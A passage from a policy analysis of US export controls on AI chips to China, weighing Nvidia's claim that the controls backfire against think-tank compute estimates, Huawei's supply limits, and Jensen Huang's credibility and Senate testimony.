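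This makes it hard to conclude much from the gap narrowing since 2023. It narrowed while Chinese companies were still training on H800s, or on better chips they had rented abroad or bought from smugglers. It could widen again as those H800s age and American developers train on Blackwell and Rubin.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may hit Chinese developers harder than any earlier one, because rented chips are their largest source of compute. But it has gaps. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. Existing operators have until February 2027 to get licences, and for some months after that, Chinese developers will still be releasing models they have already trained. If the rule does slow them down, their lag behind American developers probably won't visibly grow before the second half of 2027.

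## What would selling more chips to China do?

Selling China more AI chips would earn Nvidia money and keep more Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. But until at least 2028, it would mostly add to China's computing power rather than take sales from Huawei, because Huawei can't make enough of its better chips for its own customers. Losing orders to Nvidia might slow Huawei later, once its factories can meet demand, but by then Beijing would have little reason to let Nvidia's chips in.

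### Four alternatives to strict controls

Anyone who says the controls backfire needs a better policy to compare them with. Nvidia's argument points to four:

| Policy | What supporters hope for | What China would get |
|---|---|---|
| Sell weakened chips, such as the H20 | Revenue and CUDA users, with little help for training | Good chips for running models |
| Sell chips a generation or more old, such as the H200 | More revenue, and stronger competition for Huawei | Chips that can train leading models, at a higher cost |
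| Sell the best chips once US buyers have theirs | The most revenue, and the best reason to stay with Nvidia | The same chips as American developers, somewhat later |
| Rent out chips in US-run data centres | Revenue for American cloud companies, which can cut customers off | Compute while the contract lasts, and any models trained on it |

The policies differ in how much China would get per dollar. The next table assumes a B300 costs $40,000. The H20's price comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The H200's is the reported Chinese price in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

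| Chip | Price | Chips for $1 billion | Arithmetic speed, in H200s | Memory speed, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $11,500 | 87,000 | 13,000 | 72,000 |
| H200 | $27,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| B300 | $40,000 | 25,000 | 57,000 | 42,000 |

Per dollar, H20s would give China about a third as much performance as H200s for training but twice as much for writing answers, because training depends mostly on arithmetic and writing answers depends on memory speed. The H20 does arithmetic only about 15% as fast as the H100, though ITIF (2025), arguing against the H20 ban, called the two chips comparable, which is fair for memory.

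IFP estimates that Nvidia had supplied about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. Together, they equal only 220,000 H200s in arithmetic speed but 1.2 million in memory speed, so the sales did little to help Chinese companies train models but let them serve many more users.

Selling China only older chips limits it less than it seems to, because developers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP calculated that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful one of B300s, and the Chinese government could cover the difference with subsidies. The difference would be much larger if developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't use directly.

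A requirement that Nvidia serve American buyers first would allow few sales to China during a shortage, if officials enforced it. IFP estimated that making 100,000 new H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, because both chips use the same memory. American buyers would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Selling H200s that Nvidia already had in stock would deprive Americans of much less computing power, because few customers outside China still wanted them.

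Renting gives China the least computing power for its money. At the median price in IFP's analysis, about $2.80 an hour, an H200 costs about $25,000 a year to rent, nearly as much as it costs to buy. A billion dollars would rent about 40,000 H200s for one year, or buy slightly fewer that might last five. Buyers also have to pay for servers, electricity and a building, which narrows the difference. But a customer who rents can download a finished model and keep it even if the provider ends the contract.

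American lawmakers have still mostly treated renting as a loophole. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over rentals, has passed the House twice despite objections from industry and foreign governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Senate has not passed the bill, but the November 2026 rule now restricts large rentals.

### What do the published models find?

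IFP's December 2025 model, the most detailed, compares how much of the AI computing power made in 2026 would go to the United States and to China. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies, and would still smuggle in some Blackwells. In some scenarios, production for China also reduced the supply for Americans.

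| Scenario | US advantage in compute made in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, developers use 8-bit numbers | 1.3 to 4 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, developers use 4-bit numbers | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

An earlier IFP report looked at the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with half the B300's performance. It estimated that selling the chip to China would have cut the US advantage from 31 times to less than four times. In the most aggressive scenario, with all American chip companies selling similar products, China ended up slightly ahead.

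These figures are best read as estimates of what Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them. IFP noted that Beijing had not restricted the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers. Chinese customs officials turned the chip away the next month.

The number of chips matters more than the decision to sell them. The effect depends on whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The January 2026 rule caps exports at half of US sales, and several think tanks have estimated how many chips that would allow. In the next table, IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much each analysis expected China to produce itself in 2026.

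| Analysis | H200s sold | Stated effect | Implied Chinese output, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* | 1 million | Adds 250% to the compute China installs | 400,000 |
| CNAS (2026) | Almost 900,000 | More than twice Chinese output | Under 450,000 |
| IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* | 890,000 | Adds over 250% | Under 360,000 |
| IFP, March 2026 | Up to 1 million | About four times Chinese output | 250,000 |

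All four now appear to underestimate Chinese output. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that Chinese companies will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H200s in 2026, partly because Huawei found a way to sell chips without high-bandwidth memory. On that baseline, a million H200s from Nvidia would nearly double what China could install in a year, adding about 90% rather than 250%.

The effect on a single developer can also be hard to see in national totals. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would bring DeepSeek's computing power up to that of Colossus 2, one of xAI's largest data centres, as of March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month.

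ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), by contrast, argues that H200 sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep Chinese developers on CUDA. It opposes the US government's 25% cut of the sales for the same reasons. It also argues that the extra chips do little harm because China already has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, which is more than it can use.

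Much of the argument depends on that last claim. If Chinese companies had computing power to spare, H200s would mostly replace chips they already had or were about to buy. But ITIF also says that Chinese demand for the H200 is strong. Both can be true if the idle data centres are full of old or badly connected chips, but then the surplus is of little use for advanced AI. ITIF doesn't estimate how many Huawei chips the sales would displace.

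### How much Huawei output would the sales have to displace?

Washington approved licences for just over 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is a plausible volume for a year of sales. If all of the chips are H200s and reach China in 2026, they would add 80% to the 1.1 million H200s' worth of chips that Chinese companies make that year. They would add about 31% to everything Chinese companies could use in the spring of 2026, including rented and smuggled chips.

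China's total computing power would fall only if each H200 displaced Chinese chips with more computing power than its own, which is about that of two Huawei Ascend 950s. The whole shipment would have to displace the equivalent of Huawei's entire output for the year.

That can't easily happen within a year. A company that needs a fixed amount of computing power might buy one H200 instead of two Ascends, but the total computing power would stay the same. The next table shows the effect for different levels of Chinese demand, assuming that companies buy Nvidia's chips first and use Chinese chips to meet any remaining demand.

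| Total Chinese demand, in H200s | Chinese output displaced | Net gain for China |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million or more | None | 880,000 (80%) |
| 1.7 million | 280,000 | 600,000 (55%) |
| 1.1 million | 880,000 | None |

The middle row is a cautious guess, equal to half of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips covered by applications for US export licences. Even on that guess, about two-thirds of the shipment would be a net gain for China. The bottom row shows the case where China's own chipmakers can already meet all its needs.

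Selling Nvidia chips to China could eventually leave the country with fewer AI chips in total if losing sales to Nvidia slowed Huawei's growth. Suppose Huawei's annual output, now equal to 880,000 H200s, would grow by 60% a year without competition from Nvidia but only 40% with it, and that Nvidia would sell China 880,000 H200s every year. In the fourth year, China would add the equivalent of 3.3 million H200s with Nvidia's sales, compared with 3.6 million without them. But its accumulated total would stay higher with the sales until the sixth year. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive would therefore oppose the sales, while someone more worried about the 2030s might accept them.

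The example favors Nvidia, since memory and chipmaking machines currently limit Huawei's growth more than money does. The United States could also slow Huawei more directly by tightening its controls on chipmaking equipment, and it wouldn't have to sell China 880,000 H200s a year to do so. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* points out that Chinese factories couldn't make even as many chips as they do now without foreign tools, and criticizes the Trump administration for doing almost nothing to tighten these controls.

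### Is Huawei short of chips or short of customers?

Huawei probably had too few customers for at least some of its products in 2024, since Chinese companies bought about a million of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips despite official pressure to buy domestic ones. H20 sales may therefore have displaced some sales of Huawei's Ascend chips that year.

By 2026 China was clearly short of chips, with Huawei's Ascends sold out and prices rising. Smith (2026) observes in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that people are debating chip sales only because the controls on chipmaking equipment have worked so well. If Huawei could make as many good chips as it wanted, an American refusal to sell would matter much less to Chinese developers.

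The shortage will probably last until 2028 or later, because Chinese factories will still make too little memory. If Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions hold, Huawei could make enough Ascend chips around 2030 for Nvidia's chips to replace them on a large scale.

Chips for running models may be an exception. Huawei's 950PR doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, and SMIC seems to have the capacity to make more, so demand may already be the limit on its sales. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards don't use that memory either. If Beijing lets in the millions of cards that Chinese companies have ordered, Huawei could lose some 950PR sales. Huawei doesn't publish sales by model, so outsiders can't check this.

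### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, hoped that Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology. For sales to have that effect, developers who can buy Nvidia's chips must put less work into Huawei's software, and their reliance on Nvidia must last. For the United States to benefit, it must also be able to make some use of that reliance.

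The first part has some merit. IFP, which opposes the sales, accepts that a complete ban might lead Beijing to send more of Huawei's chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, whose engineers would improve Huawei's software faster than a state data centre's staff could. But IFP thinks it is too late to prevent this, because DeepSeek already helps Huawei, whether by choice or under pressure. DeepSeek's September 2026 release of programming tools for Ascend supports that view.

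Chinese leaders don't intend the dependence to last. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and then make its own. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from the research group Emerging Technology Observatory, describes China's own debate about the H200. Those in favour of buying say that China needs the best chips to speed up its AI and avoid falling behind, which is almost exactly why American critics don't want to sell them.

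China's dependence on American chips is also hard to use as leverage. It gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off sales, and each cutoff so far has given Beijing more reason to do without American chips.

To keep developers on its chips, Nvidia would have to sell China better ones every year or two. IFP did not expect Huawei to match the H200 until the end of 2027, but the Ascend 960DT, which should equal it in arithmetic speed, is now due in the first quarter of that year. Nvidia would soon need to offer Blackwells to stay clearly ahead. McGuire calculated that applying the H200 rule's 50% cap to Blackwell could allow sales of 2.5 million GB300s in 2027, which he said would add more than 1,000% to the compute China installed that year. Even if Chinese output doubled from Epoch AI's 2026 figure, the GB300s would add about 260%.

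Selling H200s to China could even help Huawei create the competition abroad that Huang warns about. McGuire expects Chinese companies to build data centres in other countries with Chinese chips. H200s would ease the shortage in China, which could free more Chinese chips for those data centres.

The biggest problem for the strategy is that Beijing can let in Nvidia's chips while they add to China's computing power, then block them once they start to take sales from Huawei. It seems to be doing this already, by allowing a few H200s for training while telling companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Nvidia would then displace Chinese chips, as its supporters hope, only if Beijing misjudged how many chips its own industry could supply or gave in to companies that wanted better ones.

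The two governments' rules also conflict. James reported in August 2026 that China required each Chinese company to keep most of its US-licensed H200s, thought to number up to 100,000 per company, outside the mainland. But the American rule presumes that licences for Chinese-owned data centres abroad will be denied, which leaves few places to put the chips besides Hong Kong.

When Beijing rejects American chips, offering to sell them does little harm, but it brings in no revenue and wins no CUDA users. Renting partly avoids this problem, because no chip has to pass Chinese customs and developers keep using Nvidia's software on machines that an American company controls. Renting comes closest of the four policies to creating the dependence Lutnick described, yet it is the one Washington restricted in November.

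## How should Nvidia's commercial stake affect the weight of its argument?

Nvidia's stake is a good reason to discount claims that only Nvidia can check, such as where its chips end up, but not to reject the rest of its argument, most of which outsiders can test. Nvidia's accounts and short-term forecasts have held up fairly well, but Jensen Huang's assurances about smuggling have not. Many people who disagree with him also have interests at stake.

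### What an interest changes

Fortune (2025) reported that John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 because he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on selling chips to China. Kennedy said that Huang was enormously rich and wanted to be richer, and that he didn't blame him for it.

Kennedy was right about the value of Huang's bare opinion. Someone's opinion is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to express it had the claim been false. Suppose Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, has a 95% chance of saying that controls backfire if they do, and an 80% chance if they don't. A listener who thought it 50% likely that controls backfire should move only to 54% after hearing him say so. If a disinterested analyst has a 70% chance of saying it in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, the same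 listener should move to 78% after hearing the analyst.

Nvidia's commercial stake is no reason to discount Huang's argument when he gives reasons that others can check. If he points out that Chinese companies applied for millions of American chips, the applications are as good evidence as if anyone else had cited them. And when he says something that hurts Nvidia, such as admitting that smugglers get its chips, his interest makes him more believable.

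Nvidia's main claims differ a lot in how far they depend on its word:

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What rests on Nvidia's word |
|---|---|---|
| The H20 order cost Nvidia billions | Its accounts | How firm the lost orders were |
| Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips | Licence applications, orders, grey-market prices | Very little |
| Huawei can meet Chinese demand | Estimates of its processor and memory supplies | What Nvidia hears from suppliers and customers |
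| Developers can't easily leave CUDA | Published accounts of switching | Its figures for registered developers |
| China is a $50 billion market | Other forecasts | How Nvidia reached the number |
| Nvidia's customers don't divert chips | Court cases, trade statistics | The results of its own inspections |

The last claim could become easier to check if Nvidia shared its chip location data with the government or an independent auditor. According to Mollman and Feldman, the company has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of its chips, but Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

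### What Nvidia and Huang stand to gain

An open Chinese market might eventually bring Nvidia $15 billion to $22 billion a year in extra profit, or 5–7% of its current operating profit. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia bought back 94 million shares for $19.7 billion, or about $209 each, a price that values the company at roughly $5 trillion. If investors valued the Chinese profit like the rest, the company would be worth $250 billion to $350 billion more. Huang has owned between 3% and 4% of Nvidia in recent years, so he would gain roughly $8 billion to $14 billion.

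These figures assume that Nvidia can make enough chips for everyone and that Beijing lets its companies buy them. Nvidia's stake in any one licence is much smaller. But Nvidia also has an interest in keeping Huawei from becoming a global rival, which may be worth more to it than sales in China. At its current rate of sales, losing a tenth of its worldwide revenue to Huawei would cost Nvidia about $46 billion a year, compared with the $30 billion or so it might sell in China.

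Nvidia's interest in holding back Huawei mostly matches the national interest as Washington sees it. Its interest in selling to China fits that national interest less well, because Nvidia keeps most of the profit from a sale while the whole country bears the security risk. If a sale of 100,000 chips earned Nvidia $2.2 billion but added $5 billion to the expected damage from Chinese cyberattacks, it would be good for Nvidia and bad for the United States. Nobody can measure the added damage reliably, and Nvidia has a strong financial incentive to assume that it is small.

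The two interests can also diverge over who gets scarce chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, by Bloomberg's count. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Huang why Nvidia had sold to it when American companies wanted the same chips. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. That is a normal answer for a company that wants many customers, but it is hard to reconcile with his principle that America should get the best chips first.

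### Does Nvidia tell investors the same story?

Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a securities filing, so executives tend to be more careful there than on a podcast. This makes filings a useful check on speeches, but filings are biased too, because lawyers list every risk they can think of. Investors are much more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one it exaggerated.

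The filings broadly support Huang on competition. Nvidia has named Huawei as a competitor in its annual reports since February 2024, more than a year before the H20 order, so it didn't invent the rivalry for that dispute. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia told investors that possible further controls had already reduced demand for its products, "benefiting competitors that offer alternatives less likely to be restricted". It added that, in the preliminary view of China's antitrust regulator, Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by complying with the US rules and offering them weakened chips.

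However, these are risks to Nvidia. A filing can't show that the United States is worse off, which is the harder half of the backfire argument. Nvidia's revenue outside China grew by 86% in fiscal 2026, so the demand it lost there can't have been very large.

The filing and the speeches differ more on the H200. Huang said Nvidia had "evacuated" China, which suggested an American retreat. But in August Nvidia told investors that it had written off H200 inventory because demand had "diminished", and that it had shipped only a fraction of what its US licences allowed.

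Nvidia's written statements about smuggling were also more guarded than Huang's spoken ones. While Huang was saying there was no evidence of diversion, Nvidia warned in its annual report that export violations could bring fines and criminal sanctions. In its August filing, the company said that it can't be sure its customers will follow the law, and that it could face penalties even for violations it didn't know about. These warnings show that Nvidia's lawyers wouldn't have let Huang write "no evidence" as confidently as he said it, but most exporters would include similar ones, so they don't prove that Nvidia privately doubted his assurances.

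Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero also causes confusion. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, contrasted it with an allegation by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. Culper counted smuggled chips and sales through middlemen in South-East Asia, which Huang's figure leaves out. Culper is a short-seller, which profits when a company's shares fall, so its allegation deserves at least as much skepticism as Huang's claim.

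### How good have Nvidia's predictions been?

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2022: the first US order could cost $400 million of sales in a quarter | Nvidia replaced most of the sales with the slower A800 |
| June 2023: tighter rules would do little immediate harm, but would permanently cost US companies opportunities in China | Right about the short term; the rest is still open |
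| November 2023: sales to China would fall sharply, but growth elsewhere would more than make up for it | Right |
| May 2025: Nvidia would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter | Roughly right |
| August 2025: Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if "geopolitical" issues were resolved | They weren't, and it sold about $50 million |
| August 2026: investors should assume no data-centre revenue from China in the next quarter | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there |
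| December 2025: China will export its chips and software as Huawei exported 5G | Little sign of it a year later |

Nvidia has been good at predicting how an American rule would affect its business over the next few quarters. Its worst errors came when the outcome depended on Beijing. Those errors went in both directions, so they look more like ignorance than spin. But the backfire argument is largely a prediction about how Beijing will respond to American policy, and Nvidia has shown no special skill at predicting that.

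Huang's broader predictions have a mixed record. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that the dispute over chips could do "enormous damage" to the US technology industry, and that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. China is building its own, though Huawei's output in 2026 will probably be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The US industry hasn't suffered enormous damage yet, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue is now more than 16 times the roughly $7 billion it was when he gave the interview.

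Three and a half years is arguably too short to test a warning about who will lead the industry in the 2030s, but a prediction that can't be proved wrong for another decade gives readers no reason to trust its author more now.

### What changed in November and December 2026?

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. The board reinstated him six days later, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*. President Trump had lobbied for his return and claimed credit for it: "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

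The affair bears on Huang's credibility because he had an undisclosed relationship with an executive at a customer whose honesty he was vouching for. By his account, it lasted from late 2024 until about early 2026. He told senators that his business team managed the Megaspeed account throughout. In his written testimony, he says he never gave Alice Huang confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

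The board said that input from senior officials had convinced it that Huang's return posed no national security risk. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the officials served a president who wanted Huang back. Huang also now owes his job partly to that president, who decides how many chips Nvidia can sell to China. Readers should allow for this when weighing his future statements on export policy, especially if he stops criticising the policy.

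His factual claims changed more than his policy views. In 2025 he said there was no evidence of diversion, but he now believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In October 2026 he said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's data centres and counted every one of its chips. In December he said site visits had turned up no evidence against Megaspeed, but that Nvidia was learning about the company's affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". Even if Nvidia counted every chip at the sites it visited, it couldn't have counted chips at affiliates it didn't know about.

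Huang changed his policy position only a little. In December 2025 he said Nvidia should offer China "the most competitive chips we can", according to The Next Web. A year later he told the Senate that older American chips should be free to compete abroad if the government allowed it. He also wrote in his testimony that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. He meant mainly how China obtains restricted technology, but his case against the controls had always relied on his reading of geopolitics too.

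### Did Huang mislead the public?

Warren told the hearing that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify selling chips to China, and had also lied to investors, according to Hendrix's transcript. Her examples included his assurances about China's military, smuggling and Megaspeed. When she demanded a yes or no on whether one of his past statements about Megaspeed was true, he answered, "I made statements that were truthful". Rupar (2026) transcribed the exchange, and *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) reported the same reply.

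Her case is strongest on smuggling. Her June letter cites interviews from May and November 2025 in which he claimed there was no evidence of it. He gave the second on 20 November, the day the Justice Department announced arrests over the export of AI technology to China. The Financial Times and the New York Times had already published long investigations. By then his claim was plainly wrong, whether or not he believed it.

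Whether Huang lied depends on what he knew, which isn't public, though the Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing. He may not have looked very hard, since Nvidia earned money from the chips either way. His House interview doesn't settle whether he lied. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) reports that he said "I do not recall" 138 times, by the count of the two committee chairmen who released the transcript. That is about once every five minutes over 11 hours of questions, which could reflect a poor memory, careful lawyers or something to hide.

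Huang's claims may also have affected policy. In March 2026 Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the commerce secretary to investigate whether the claims had misled officials into granting Nvidia export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

People who relied on Huang's word about where Nvidia's chips go should now give it very little weight. But his argument about Huawei is no weaker than before, because it never depended on Megaspeed's honesty.

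### Who else has something to gain?

American AI developers that support the controls compete with Chinese ones. Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes selling powerful chips to China, loses customers if DeepSeek or Moonshot offers a similar model for less. Selling chips to China may also leave fewer for American buyers. Amazon and Microsoft backed a 2025 bill that would have made Nvidia serve American customers first, and Amazon sells chips that compete with Nvidia's. Warren says Huang lobbied hard against such provisions. All of these companies could still sincerely believe their national security arguments.

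Politicians and officials have stakes too. The Treasury collects the 25% tariff on H200s bound for China. According to Decoding Fox News, Warren said at the hearing that President Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and that the commerce secretary's family seemed to own some as well. She also noted that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards the president's new ballroom. Warren has a political stake of her own, because she is a leading opponent of this administration and a scandal about Nvidia is useful to her.

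Some of the research that contradicts Huang comes from Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, which have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI. But both groups publish their assumptions, so a sceptic can change the numbers and see how the results change. Nvidia has never published the assumptions behind its $50 billion estimate.

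Chinese state media often repeat the claim that American controls backfire. They would do so even if it were false, because Beijing wants the controls lifted and wants to look unharmed by them. Beijing's actions are better evidence of what it believes. In the trade talks of 2025, China reportedly asked Washington to relax its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, yet it has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved. This suggests that Beijing thinks the controls on what goes into Chinese chips are hurting it, but doesn't much mind controls that shield its chipmakers from competition with Nvidia.

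The measured performance of Huawei's chips is better evidence than the company's own statements, because Huawei has had reasons both to understate and to overstate how good they are. In 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that Americans exaggerated the company's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. Such modesty makes new sanctions less likely. But Huawei also needs to persuade Chinese customers to buy its chips and developers to learn its software, and since September 2025 it has published ambitious plans for new chips.

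### Do disinterested people agree with Huang?

Milton Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project and doesn't work for Nvidia, also argues that the controls are "visibly backfiring". He says they push Chinese companies towards local suppliers, which helps Beijing reach the self-sufficiency it wants. He blames Washington politicians for thinking they can control the spread of digital technology, and American companies for lobbying to keep out foreign competitors.

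Mueller's support helps Huang less than it seems to, because the two start from different premises. Huang told the Senate that America "must win the global AI competition". Mueller thinks there is no race to win, that AI is not a weapon, and that American companies came to lead the digital economy through open markets. Someone who rejects those views can't rely on his conclusion. He also stresses that Beijing was already spending billions to replace foreign chips, which makes it harder to blame the controls for Huawei's rise. Still, he shows that an intelligent person who doesn't sell chips can oppose the controls.

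Zvi Mowshowitz rejects Huang's case even though he owns Nvidia shares and would presumably profit if Huang prevailed. The New York Fed's study supports Huang on the cost to American suppliers, but it doesn't assess whether the security benefits justify that cost.
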